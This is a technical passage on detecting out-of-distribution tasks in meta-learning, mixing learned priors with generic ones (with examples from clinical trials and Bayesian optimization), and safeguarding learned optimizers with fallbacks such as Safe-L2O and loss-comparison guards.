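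The one-step-ahead losses of a single task can supply the bets. After each label, the detector multiplies its capital by g(y)/p(y), where p is the learner's predicted probability density and g is a generic predictor's. If the labels follow p, the expected value of this ratio is 1. The logarithm of the capital is the learner's total loss minus the generic predictor's, so the capital reaches 20 and the alarm sounds when the learner's total loss is higher by log 20, or about 3.0.

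In the linear example, suppose the generic predictor gives y a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At x = 1, a noise-free label from the slope of −1 gives the learner a log loss of 99.0 and the generic predictor a log loss of 1.4, which triggers the alarm immediately. A label from the slope of 1.1 reduces the capital to 0.10. The 5% guarantee holds only if the learner's probabilities are correct on familiar tasks, and an overconfident learner would cause more false alarms.

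Conformal test martingales avoid this assumption for a stream of whole tasks. They assign each new task a p-value by comparing it with the tasks before it. If the tasks are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the method as gambling against that uniform distribution. One fair bet multiplies the capital by 1/(2√p), which averages 1 when p is uniform. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, so two in a row raise it from 1 to 25 and trigger the alarm.

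The capital tends to shrink while nothing is wrong, which delays later alarms. With this bet, 100 ordinary tasks typically reduce it to about four billionths, and it would then take 14 consecutive p-values of 0.01 to reach 20. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews conformal versions of two classical procedures, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, that in effect let the betting begin at any time. They limit how often false alarms occur instead of the probability that one ever occurs. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a similar scheme that starts a new test at every step and sounds the alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has error probability δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. With δ = 5% the guarantee is only 20 steps, so a designer who wants at least 1,000 needs δ = 0.1%.

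### Detecting a change of task within a stream

These tests assume known boundaries between tasks. But a robot's surroundings can change without notice, so its recent examples may come from two different tasks. *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* introduces MOCA (meta-learning via online changepoint analysis) for this situation. MOCA assumes that the task changes at each step with probability λ, called the hazard rate. It keeps a belief b(r) over the run length r, the number of past examples that belong to the current task. It also keeps a copy of the meta-learner for each possible r, adapted to the last r examples.

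To predict a label, MOCA averages the copies' predictions, weighted by b(r). Once it sees the true label y, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b(r | y) ∝ p(y | x, last r examples) × b(r).

For the next step, MOCA then assigns probability λ to a run length of zero and moves the remaining 1 − λ of the probability at each run length r to r + 1. If the meta-learner also models inputs, MOCA can update its belief about the run length after seeing x but before predicting. Every step is differentiable, so meta-training can use a long stream of data that isn't divided into tasks.

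On a stream of sine curves with changing amplitude and phase, MOCA usually detected a change after one example. Its loss was close to that of a learner told about every change. It missed a change when the old and new curves were very similar, and was late when the first new point fit the old curve. Changes were harder to detect in a decision problem where rewards depended on a hidden radius, because only inputs between the old and new radius gave evidence of a change. When this problem changed often, MOCA did no better than learners that always used a fixed number of recent examples.

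MOCA detects that the task has changed, but not that the new task is OOD, because it assumes that every new task comes from the meta-training distribution. Suppose that λ = 0.1, and that the new label has density 0.01 under the old task and 0.2 under the learned prior. The two products are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the probability of a change is 0.02/0.029, or 69%. If both densities were a million times smaller, as they might be for an OOD task, the result would still be 69%, because Bayes' rule again cancels the shared factor, which is the evidence of misfit. A designer could keep the sum of the products, 0.029 here, and use its negative logarithm as a score.

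LEEDS, a system by Sow and colleagues, uses a high loss on new data to detect a change of task and a separate energy score, computed from the classifier's outputs, to detect OOD data. It updates its shared starting weights once for a familiar task, but keeps updating them throughout an OOD task.

### What a fair test includes

Detectors often look good because their tests use one large, obvious shift. A more informative test starts with no shift and increases the severity in steps. When Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD this way, its AUROC rose from 0.5 to 1.0 as the shift did more damage. It rarely flagged small harmless shifts but did flag larger harmless ones. Severity also determines whether an alarm is useful. Podkopaev and Ramdas added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest consistently reduced the reliability of a classifier's prediction sets.

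The test should also cover several kinds of shift, including harmless ones, because a detector that always raised an alarm would score perfectly on harmful shifts alone. Nguyen and colleagues compared detectors on seven shifts that materially lowered a PFN's accuracy and seven that did not. One detector, H-divergence, caught five of the harmful shifts every time, but it also raised an alarm at least 90% of the time on five of the harmless ones. Park and colleagues' results with the conditional neural process showed that training on more than one family of tasks also matters.

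Designers should choose every setting without using OOD data, since they won't know in advance which OOD tasks will arrive. For their main results, however, Nguyen and colleagues chose one of CALD's settings for each dataset using known OOD batches, and they acknowledge that their false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover this procedure. With that setting fixed, CALD detected OOD batches about as well on average, and its false-alarm rates were close to the bound.

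When a detector is tested on a data stream, the scoring rules need as much care as the detector. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) counts an alarm before the change as a false alarm, an alarm after it as a detection, and no alarm by the end of the stream as a miss. Earlier versions of the paper stated this rule but reported detection rates that did not follow it. A later version rescored the results and withdrew three claims that the paper's detector was superior.

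Finally, the test should measure the whole system's loss when it responds to alarms. Sow and colleagues compared LEEDS with and without its OOD check and found that the check improved performance by about 4.3%. AUROC could not have shown this improvement, because it measures only how well the scores rank tasks.

### When the higher AUROC gives the worse system

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones with false-alarm rates that nobody would accept. Suppose, for example, that 1% of tasks are OOD. The learner has a loss of 0.1 on familiar tasks and 5.0 on OOD tasks, and the fallback has a loss of 0.5 on both. A false alarm then adds 0.4 to the loss on a task, and a miss adds 4.5.

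Detector A scores every OOD task above 94% of familiar tasks but can't distinguish OOD tasks from the other 6%, so its AUROC is 0.94 + 0.06/2 = 0.97. Detector B scores 80% of OOD tasks above every familiar task but can't distinguish the other 20% from familiar tasks, so its AUROC is 0.80 + 0.20/2 = 0.90.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| OOD tasks caught with 1% false alarms | 17% | 80% |
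| Mean loss with 1% false alarms | 0.145 | 0.117 |
| Mean loss with 5% false alarms | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| Mean loss at the detector's best threshold | 0.128 | 0.113 |

Without a detector, the mean loss would be 0.149 if the learner handled every task and 0.5 if the fallback did. With 1% false alarms, detector A therefore barely improves on using the learner alone, despite its higher AUROC. Even at its best threshold, where it catches every OOD task, it does worse than detector B because it also sends 6% of familiar tasks to the fallback.

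Which detector is better depends on how common OOD tasks are. With each detector at its best threshold, A has the lower mean loss when more than about 2.6% of tasks are OOD. If 10% are, A's mean loss is 0.162 and B's is 0.230. A designer who doesn't know the base rate should compare the detectors' losses over a range of plausible rates.

The calculation also assumes that the learner fails on every OOD task. If its loss on some of them were 0.1, as on familiar tasks, flagging one of those tasks would raise the system's loss on it by 0.4, even though the flag would count as correct in the AUROC.

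## Mixing the learned prior with a generic one

A threshold sends each task either to the learner or to the fallback, and a mistake in either direction adds to the loss. A designer can do without the threshold by running both predictors on every task and letting the data decide how much to trust each. The combined model gives a broad generic prior a small weight ε and the learned prior the rest:

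p_mix(Y | X) = (1 − ε) p_learned(Y | X) + ε p_generic(Y | X).

Each term contains the joint probability of a task's labels that served earlier as a task score. After the labels arrive, Bayes' rule moves the generic prior's weight from ε to

w = ε p_generic(Y | X) / p_mix(Y | X).

For a new query, the mixture averages the two adapted predictions, with weight 1 − w on the learned prior's prediction and w on the generic prior's. If the labels fit the learned prior, w shrinks and the mixture behaves almost like the learner alone. If they fit the generic prior much better, w approaches 1.

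### A bound on the cost

Neither term of the mixture can be negative, so p_mix is at least as large as each of them. Taking negative logarithms gives

−log p_mix ≤ −log p_generic + log(1/ε)

−log p_mix ≤ −log p_learned + log(1/(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, the mixture's total loss exceeds the generic prior's by at most 2.30 nats (the unit of loss for natural logarithms) and the learned prior's by at most 0.11 nats. These limits apply to the whole task, however many labels it has, and hold for every dataset, even if both priors are wrong. They also hold if the predictors are two non-Bayesian networks that give a probability for each label in turn, provided that a program computes w from their accumulated losses.

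The odds on the generic prior equal the betting alarm's capital, p_generic/p_learned, times ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, when the capital reaches the alarm level of 20, the odds are 20/9 and the generic prior's weight w is 69%.

In the linear example, let the generic prior for the slope have mean 0 and standard deviation 10, compared with 1 and 0.1 for the learned prior, and let ε = 0.1. The table gives the total loss in nats on two labels, at x = 1 and x = 2. (A loss can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.)

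| Labels | Learned prior | Generic prior | Mixture | Final generic weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 2.2 (slope 1.1) | −1.45 | 2.65 | −1.35 | 0.2% |
| 0.7 and 1.4 (slope 0.7) | 1.88 | 2.65 | 1.93 | 4.9% |
| −1 and −2 (slope −1) | 164.8 | 2.65 | 4.95 | over 99.9% |
| 3 and 3 (a constant) | 114.8 | 92.7 | 95.0 | over 99.9% |

When the slope is a familiar 1.1, the mixture's loss is 0.10 nats higher than that of the learned prior alone. When the slope is −1, the generic prior gets nearly all the weight, and the mixture correctly predicts −3.0 at x = 3, instead of the learner's −2.0.

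The bounds apply to the combined loss on the support labels and the queries. On the queries alone, the mixture can do worse than the generic prior by up to log(1/w), where w is the generic prior's weight after the support set. For the slope of 1.1, this is 6.3 nats instead of 2.3. The mixture therefore gives less protection when the support set looks ordinary and only the queries are out of distribution.

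A PFN learns its prior from its training datasets, so its designer can mix in a generic prior by drawing a share ε of those datasets from a generic source. A single network then learns the mixture, and the bounds hold only to the extent that the network approximates exact inference.

### Historical patients in clinical trials

Medical statisticians use this kind of mixture when they reuse data from earlier trials. Reusing data lets a trial recruit fewer patients if the earlier placebo patients resemble the new ones, but biases the result if they differ. *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014) addresses this problem by adding a vague component to a meta-analytic-predictive prior. That prior treats the placebo response in each trial as a draw from a common distribution, estimates the distribution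 from the old trials, which act as training tasks, and predicts the response in the next trial. For response rates, the vague component can be a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, according to *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, which describes that component's weight as the probability that the old and new data conflict.

Schmidli and Weber (2018) give the example of a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. A traditional design would give the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to another 24, but eight similar trials had already measured the response to placebo.

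Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, cite a 2022 lung fibrosis trial as a practical use of robust mixture priors. The trial tested the drug BI 1015550 on 147 patients for 12 weeks. *Phosphodiesterase 4B inhibition* reports that, among patients taking no other antifibrotic drug, lung capacity changed by a median of +5.7 mL with the drug (95% credible interval −39.1 to 50.5) and −81.7 mL with the placebo (−133.5 to −44.8). The intervals do not overlap, but these results do not show how much the external data contributed.

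Weru and colleagues simulated trials with 20 treated patients, 20 new controls and 15 historical controls, giving the historical and generic components of the prior equal weight. Without the historical data, the test had a false-positive rate of 2.5% and a 75% chance of detecting a real effect of a chosen size. When the old and new control means differed by at most 0.1 standard deviations, the mixture raised that chance by up to 9.8 percentage points over an ordinary test with the same maximum false-positive rate. When they could differ by 0.5, the gain fell to at most 0.8 points and the false-positive rate reached 5.2%. With no limit on the difference, the mixture was never more likely to detect the effect than an ordinary test with the same maximum false-positive rate. Historical data therefore help only if the statistician has reason to expect a small difference, whereas the log-loss bounds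 require no such knowledge.

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) presents mixture priors as a simple way to borrow less from old data when they disagree with new data. The agency considers choosing the weights the main difficulty and asks companies to simulate plausible degrees of conflict before the trial.

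### Ensembles of past optimization runs

The same idea can speed up Bayesian optimization, a search for the best settings of a slow process such as training a neural network. After each trial run, the search fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next settings. Past searches on other datasets can guide the early choices. *Scalable Meta-Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (Feurer, Letham and Bakshy, 2018) combines one Gaussian process from each past search with a "target model" fitted only to the current one, which serves as the generic fallback.

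Their ranking-weighted Gaussian process ensemble (RGPE) judges each model by how well it orders the settings tried so far, because a search needs to find the best settings and not their exact scores:

1. Draw a random function from each model's posterior at those settings.
2. Count the pairs of settings that each function puts in the wrong order. For the target model, predict each result with that result left out, so that the model can't benefit from having seen it.
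3. Give the draw to the model with the fewest errors. The target model wins any tie for first place that includes it.
4. Repeat, and set each model's weight to the share of draws it wins.

When there are many useless past models, one of them can still score best by luck. A random ordering of five settings is correct with probability 1/120, so the chance that at least one of 200 random models orders them correctly is above 80%. RGPE therefore discards any past model whose median error count exceeds the 95th percentile of the target model's error count.

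Feurer and colleagues tested RGPE by tuning a support vector machine on each of 50 datasets, using searches on the other 49 as past data. RGPE had the best average rank of the methods compared from the fifth evaluation to the twentieth. An earlier ensemble, TST-R, started faster with one choice of its bandwidth setting, but by the fifteenth evaluation it had fallen behind a search that used no past data. On eight image classifiers at Facebook, RGPE found better settings in nine evaluations than the ordinary search found in 20. The target model's weight grew to 50% by the end. The researchers expect the target model to take all the weight eventually, because past models accumulate ranking errors, but these runs were too short to reach that point.

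RGPE's weights don't come from likelihoods, so the log-loss bounds don't apply. RGPE also averages the models' functions instead of their probability distributions, which can hide disagreement between the models. Suppose two models with equal weight predict 0 and 10, each with a variance of 1. RGPE predicts 5 with a variance of 0.5, so it is more confident than either model. A Bayesian mixture also has a mean of 5, but its variance is 26.

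Later methods change how the weights are set or which models are combined. The survey *Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes TransBO, a two-phase method that uses constrained optimization to learn how to combine past and current models. *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) includes weights fitted by regularized regression. It argues for keeping them positive, because a negative weight would invert a past function, and the result is unlikely to resemble the current problem. *Deep Ranking Ensembles for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) replaces the Gaussian processes with neural networks trained to rank settings.

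### A generic prior that is too broad or also wrong

A broader generic prior delays the fallback because it spreads its probability over more possible labels and so gives less to the ones that occur. In the linear example, making the generic prior ten times wider adds about 2.3 nats to its loss, which has the same effect on its weight as making ε ten times smaller. The prior's breadth is why its weight fell from 10% to 4.9% on the slope of 0.7, even though that slope is rare under the learned prior.

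With two labels, the generic prior gets more than half the weight once the slope drops below about 0.60. This threshold would be 0.67 if the generic prior's standard deviation were 1, and 0.48 if it were 1,000. The delay in shifting weight to the generic prior does little harm here, because two examples already move the learner five sixths of the way from its prior mean to the true slope. The delay would matter more with noisier labels or a narrower learned prior.

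Statisticians call the extreme case Lindley's paradox. In Weru and colleagues' simpler design, with 20 new patients, 15 historical ones and equal prior weights, suppose the new mean lies two prior standard deviations from the historical one. Bayes' rule then leaves the historical prior a weight of 52% if the generic component is worth one patient's data, and 95% if it is nearly flat. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows that the paradox arises because the prior weight stays fixed while the generic component's variance grows, and that choosing the two together avoids it. In the linear example, making the generic prior ten times wider would require ten times higher prior odds on it. This would raise ε from 0.1 to 0.53 and the maximum extra loss relative to the learned prior from 0.11 to 0.75 nats.

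The weight can also lag when the better predictor changes as data accumulate. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) calls this the catch-up phenomenon. A flexible generic model often predicts badly at first and well later, but its weight reflects its total loss. Suppose it loses 1 nat per label to the learner over the first 20 labels and then gains 0.5 nats per label. With ε = 0.1, it needs another 45 labels to hold most of the weight. To fix this, the paper puts the prior on sequences of switches between models, so that a model can take over without first making up its early losses. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) uses this method to average classifiers in a neural network. Some Bayesians object that the phenomenon only shows that the models or priors were poorly chosen, and that the statistician should replace those instead.

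Shifting the weight quickly doesn't help if the generic prior is wrong too. In the table's last row, the labels are 3 and 3, but both priors allow only lines through zero. The generic prior fits less badly, so it gets nearly all the weight. It predicts 5.4 at x = 3 with a standard deviation of 0.17, although the correct value is 3. The weight measures only which prior fits better, but the mixture's total loss still reveals the problem. It is 95.0, compared with 4.95 for the slope of −1, so a designer should keep an alarm on that total.

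Weru and colleagues found a less obvious version of this failure. They centered a normal generic component on the historical mean and gave it as much information as one patient. In a trial with 20 new patients, that component pulls the estimate 1/21 of the way towards the historical mean, so the error grows without limit as the conflict grows. The false-positive rate eventually approached 100%, even though the historical prior had lost all its weight. A heavier-tailed generic component, a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, prevented this but produced slightly more false positives under moderate conflict.

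### Agents that act before the weight moves

A wrong prior can cost an agent more than prediction loss, because its actions determine both its rewards and the data it sees. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a possible task from its posterior at each step and takes the action that is best for it. If the agent takes H actions and the mean rewards of different actions in a task differ by at most B, using the wrong prior changes its expected total reward by at most

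2H² × TV × B.

TV is the total variation distance between the wrong prior and the true one, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of tasks. One factor of H appears because each step gives the agent another chance to choose differently from an agent with the correct prior. The other appears because, after a different choice, the agent may lose up to B at every step. The researchers also construct priors for which the loss is about a quarter of this bound, so any general bound must include the factor H².

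This result limits how far the log-loss guarantee carries over to rewards. Adding a generic prior with weight ε moves the learned prior by a distance of at most ε, so if the learned prior was correct, the mixture loses at most 2H²εB in reward. For ten actions (H = 10) with B = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 20, twice the most the agent could lose. With ε = 0.001, the bound is a useful 0.2, but the generic prior then takes longer to gain weight on a foreign task.

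A small weight on the generic prior may be enough over long horizons. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) analyses a special case in which the prior gives the true model probability p. When p is small, the reward lost over T steps is at most of order √(T/p). If only the generic prior allows the true model, a mixture with ε = 0.1 gives that model a tenth of the probability that the generic prior does, which raises the bound by a factor of about 3.2.

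The agent may never collect the evidence that would change the mixture weight over a short horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues built a problem with 20 actions, 16 possible tasks and ten steps. Four of the actions help identify the task but never give much reward. Thompson sampling never chose them, even with the correct prior, because they are not the best action in any task. An agent that valued information for its next decision tried them first and, with the correct prior, collected much more reward than any version of Thompson sampling. A mixture with Thompson sampling has the same weakness if only unattractive actions can distinguish a foreign task from a familiar one.

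Some early mistakes also end the task. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. If the learned prior makes poor recommendations, the visitor may leave before the generic prior gains enough weight. In pure prediction, a bad early forecast doesn't change the later labels, so the mixture can still use them to correct its weights.

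## Switching between a learned and a standard optimizer

Early mistakes matter less in neural network training, because the training program can measure the loss every few steps and restore the earlier weights if the loss has risen. The program can therefore use a learned optimizer with a standard one as the fallback, and switch between them many times during a single task.

Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, trained a typical learned optimizer, a recurrent network with two layers of 20 cells, to update the weights of a small MNIST classifier for 100 steps at a time. On the same classifier and dataset, it made faster progress than standard optimizers at first, but after about 1,000 steps the loss began to rise. When it was used to train a convolutional network, still on MNIST, it diverged very quickly.

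Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, explain why long runs fail. If the optimizer makes an error ε_n at step n, the weights at a later step m differ from the ideal ones by about

Σ_{n<m} C_{n,m} ε_n,

where C_{n,m} describes how an error at step n carries through to step m. Meta-training usually starts each practice run from random weights, so the optimizer gets plenty of practice on early steps and little on late ones. A long run can therefore take it out of distribution even on a familiar dataset, through weights that its own updates produced.

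### Safe-L2O: checking a residual

In *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020) check every learned update against a standard algorithm. Let T(x) be the result of applying one step of the standard algorithm to x. At a solution, T(x) = x, so the residual ‖x − T(x)‖ measures how far x is from satisfying this condition. For gradient descent with step size λ, the residual is λ times the length of the gradient.

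Their method, Safe-L2O, keeps a reference value r, which starts as the residual at the starting point, and a constant c below 1. At each iteration it does the following:

1. Compute the learned optimizer's proposal y from the current point x.
2. If ‖y − T(y)‖ ≤ c × r, move to y. Otherwise, move to T(x).
3. If the residual at the new point is at most c × r, lower r, for example by multiplying it by a fixed factor or averaging it with the new residual.

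For f(x) = x²/2 with λ = 0.5, the standard step is T(x) = x/2 and the residual is |x|/2. In this example, the method starts at x = 8 with r = 4 and c = 0.9, and halves r each time it accepts a proposal. If the learned optimizer proposes 2, the residual is 1, below the limit of 3.6, so the method accepts it and lowers r to 2. If the next proposal is 3, the residual is 1.5, below the new limit of 1.8, so the method accepts it and lowers r to 1, even though 3 is further from the solution than 2. If the third proposal is 5, the residual is 2.5, above the limit of 0.9, so the method rejects it and moves from 3 to T(3) = 1.5.

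Heaton and colleagues allow this slack on purpose because a good learned optimizer sometimes makes things worse for a step or two before reaching a better final result.

The convergence theorem requires T to be "averaged", meaning that it is a weighted average of the identity and a map that never increases the distance between two points. Gradient descent on a smooth convex function qualifies if its step size is small enough. The points that T leaves unchanged must be exactly the solutions, and the residual must grow without limit far from the origin. Under these conditions, the distance from the iterates to the set of solutions tends to zero, however bad the learned optimizer is. If the method accepts only finitely many learned updates, the standard algorithm eventually runs alone and converges. If it accepts infinitely many, r shrinks to zero and so does the residual, because steps of T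 never increase it.

The tests covered four convex problems. In one, the optimizer had to recover a sparse signal with 500 entries from 250 noisy measurements. About 10% of the entries were non-zero in training and 20% in the shifted test, where they also tended to be larger. On the shifted problems, the unguarded optimizer diverged, while Safe-L2O converged and used the fallback only at iterations 2, 7 and 12. In a related sparse-coding problem, the fallback ran on about half of the test cases at iteration 3 and on none at iteration 7. In image denoising, where the noise changed from Gaussian to salt-and-pepper, the fallback ran intermittently after iteration 2. In a least-squares problem, the fallback never ran, and the learned optimizer did about as well on shifted data as on familiar data.

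These counts cover only the iterations for which the optimizer had learned parameters, which was 20 in the denoising test. After that, the fallback takes every step by design, so it takes most of the steps in a long run.

### Comparing losses directly

Vítků and colleagues replace the residual with the loss itself. Their guard repeats four steps:

1. Make two copies of the current weights.
2. Train one copy for ten steps with the learned optimizer and the other for ten steps with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using the same ten mini-batches (small random samples of the training data).
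3. Average each copy's loss over ten fresh mini-batches.
4. Keep the copy with the lower loss and discard the other.

The comparison comes after ten steps because the learned optimizer tends to begin with exploratory moves that raise the loss, and it needs these moves to work. The following trace uses invented losses and starts from a loss of 2.30.

| Steps | Loss with learned optimizer | Loss with SGD | Copy kept |
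|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.60 | 2.20 | Learned |
| 11–20 | 1.10 | 1.50 | Learned |
| 21–30 | 1.25 | 1.05 | SGD |
| 31–40 | 0.90 | 1.01 | Learned |

In the third block the learned optimizer raises the loss from 1.10 to 1.25, so the guard switches to SGD. Both optimizers then start again from SGD's weights, and in the fourth block the guard switches back to the learned optimizer.

The convergence theorem assumes that the loss f is strongly convex and smooth, which means that its curvature lies between two positive numbers m and M in every direction. It also assumes that the guard compares exact losses. Gradient descent with a step size λ below 2/M lowers the loss by at least

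λ(1 − λM/2) ‖∇f(w)‖²

at each step from weights w. The guard accepts a learned update only if it reaches a lower loss than gradient descent would, so every step makes at least this much progress. Under strong convexity, ‖∇f(w)‖² is at least 2m times the gap between the current loss and the minimum. With λ = 1/M, each step therefore multiplies the gap by at most 1 − m/M. (The published proof divides by 2m where it should multiply, which gives the wrong rate and an unnecessary extra limit on λ, but the conclusion holds.) With SGD as the fallback, the theorem also needs unbiased gradients, bounded noise and a step size that decays in proportion to 1/i at step i.

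Neural network losses are not convex, so neither theorem covers them. Vítků and colleagues state that their guard converges to a local minimum in the non-convex case, but their inequality implies only that the gradient shrinks to zero, which can also happen at a saddle point.

### Tests on new datasets and new networks

The experiments used the optimizer trained on the small MNIST classifier and had SGD without momentum as the fallback. Circles and Spirals are simple two-dimensional datasets, and the other new datasets contain photographs.

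| Network and dataset | Learned optimizer alone | Safe-L2O | Loss guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | Fast, then diverged after about 1,000 steps | Stable, but slower at first | Fast, then mostly SGD |
| Small network, Circles | Fast, then diverged | Stable, but slower at first | Fast, but began to diverge after 20,000 steps |
| Small network, Spirals | Fast | Slower | Fast, and better than either component after 50,000 steps |
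| Convolutional, MNIST | Diverged quickly | Diverged | Close to SGD |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Diverged quickly | Diverged quickly | SGD from the beginning |
| Convolutional, 50 Tiny ImageNet classes | Diverged | Diverged quickly | Almost identical to SGD |

The paper plots which optimizer the guard chose over time but gives no percentages. The plots show that the guard moved to SGD gradually on MNIST and almost immediately on the larger convolutional networks. When both the dataset and the network were new, the guard therefore prevented a failure but gained nothing over SGD. More surprisingly, on Spirals, SGD got stuck at a poor solution that the learned optimizer got past, and alternating between the two eventually did better than either alone.

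Vítků and colleagues write that Safe-L2O is guaranteed to converge even where it diverged in practice, but its theorem does not apply to these networks. A small gradient shows that a convex problem is nearly solved, but in a neural network it may only mean that the weights have reached a flat region with a high loss. A residual test could accept a jump into such a region, while a comparison of losses would reject it.

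The choice of fallback limits these results. Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, often beat the guarded optimizer in the long run. On Spirals, using Adam as the fallback gave considerably better results than using SGD, but the theorem requires a fallback that provably converges. The fallback also needs suitable settings for the new task. At first the researchers gave SGD too large a step size on some convolutional networks, and the guarded optimizer diverged whenever it switched to SGD.

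### When the comparison is too noisy

Near a minimum, the two copies have almost the same loss, and ten mini-batches may not be enough to show which is better. Vítků and colleagues attribute the late divergence on Circles to this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true losses are 0.100 for SGD and 0.102 for the learned optimizer, and that the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.005. The guard then keeps the worse copy 34% of the time, and the errors can build up. With 2,000 mini-batches, the standard deviation would fall to 0.00035, and the guard would almost never choose wrongly.

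In a supplement, they reran three unstable experiments with 2,000 mini-batches per comparison and 2,000 or 5,000 steps between comparisons, and the instability disappeared. This supports their noise explanation, although they changed both settings at once. They did not rerun the case they describe as diverging "significantly", in which a second learned optimizer, trained on CIFAR-10, trained a convolutional network on MNIST. In that case, the guard switched rapidly between the two optimizers after 100,000 steps, as the noise explanation would predict.

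Long intervals between comparisons can lose progress made early in training. The original learned optimizer was useful on MNIST for about 1,000 steps and then diverged, so if the first comparison came at step 2,000, all of that progress could be lost. The researchers suggest, but did not test, starting with short intervals and lengthening them once the noise in the two losses is as large as the difference between them.

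### What the guard costs

For every ten steps it keeps, the loss guard computes 20 losses and 19 gradients, because the two copies share only the first gradient. SGD alone needs ten gradients. If a gradient takes three times as much computation as a loss, a common rule of thumb, the guard uses about 2.6 times as much computation as SGD. Training the two copies in parallel on two processors takes only about a third longer than SGD alone.

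Safe-L2O's check needs the gradient at each proposed point. If gradients are exact, checking an accepted proposal adds almost no computation, because the next step starts at that point and needs the same gradient. With mini-batches, the next step uses new data, so the check adds a gradient computation to every step, and this computation can't start until the learned optimizer has made its proposal.

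On the convex problems, learned optimizers reduce the computation needed for familiar tasks by several orders of magnitude, so a check that adds little computation is clearly worthwhile. For neural networks, the learned optimizer has to reduce computation by more than a factor of about 2.6 to justify the guard. This is possible early in a familiar task but not on the convolutional networks, where the guard used all the extra computation and only matched SGD. A designer could reduce this waste by dropping the learned optimizer after it loses many comparisons in a row, but might then miss a later stage where it would help.

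### Why switching is easier here than elsewhere

The loss guard measures whether the learned optimizer is doing harm, which the detectors in earlier sections could only infer from how unfamiliar a task was. It needs no task score, calibration tasks or definition of a familiar task. The guard works because the training data have labels, which a PFN lacks for its queries, so the program can measure success at any step. The program must also be able to undo a bad step, which it does by restoring the old weights. An agent cannot do the same for a recommendation that has driven a visitor away.

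The measurement covers only the training loss, however. Huang and colleagues found that learned optimizers tended to overfit ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when they used the data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) that suited a standard optimizer. A guard that compares training losses would favor the learned optimizer here, even if the network it produced did worse on new images. Comparing losses on held-out data would help, but those data would then be used to choose between the two networks, so the designer would need a separate set for the final test.

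### Guarantees without a guard

Sucker and Ochs (2024) object in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize* that safeguards restrict a learned algorithm until it performs much like a hand-designed one. Safe-L2O's slow start on MNIST fits this objection, but the loss guard kept most of the early speed. Sucker and Ochs instead leave the algorithm unrestricted. Nobody can observe convergence in a finite run, so they identify observable properties of a run that together imply it. They then measure how often training runs have these properties and derive a lower bound on the probability that a run on a new problem converges.

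A guarantee that an optimizer will eventually converge is little help to a robot that has time for only a fixed number of iterations. Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, therefore bound the error after a given number of steps and train the optimizer to minimize that bound. Their method also applies to MAML. The guaranteed performance of the learned optimizers was better than the measured performance of the corresponding standard methods.

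Both guarantees hold only for new problems from the training distribution. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (Ranjan, Park and Stellato, 2026) extends the guarantee to every distribution within a chosen distance of the training sample. The method learns only step sizes and similar settings, by minimizing the worst expected loss over those distributions. A distance of zero gives ordinary meta-training, and a very large distance gives classical worst-case design. The method did better than both on shifted problems.

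The theoretical distance is hard to use, though. For a smooth convex problem, the main term in Ranjan and colleagues' bound on it shrinks like N^(−1/q), where N is the number of training problems and q grows with the square of the number of iterations. For ten iterations, q is 89, so halving this term would take about 2⁸⁹ times as many training problems. Ranjan and colleagues call the bound conservative and choose the distance by cross-validation in their experiments.

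A simpler option is to stop using the learned optimizer after a fixed number of iterations. *Greedy Learning to Optimize with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that switching to gradient descent after some iteration trivially recovers its standard convergence rate. The paper instead pulls the learned steps gradually towards a safe method during training, which may keep some of their advantage. A fixed switch would prevent late divergence on a convex problem, but it would not help if the learned optimizer fails in its first few steps.

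### How far newer learned optimizers generalize

Learned optimizers have improved greatly since these guards appeared. VeLO, from 2022, took 4,000 TPU-months of meta-training on a wide range of tasks. *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) reduced meta-training to 24 GPU-hours and outperformed tuned standard optimizers on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reduced it to 4.5 GPU-hours, using four classification tasks with 8 × 8-pixel images. The resulting optimizer stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in its meta-training tasks. *Celo2* reports that VeLO failed on models above 600 million parameters. The Celo2 optimizer also ran for 50,000 steps on ImageNet, 25 times longer than its longest meta-training run, and outperformed a tuned AdamW, a variant of Adam.

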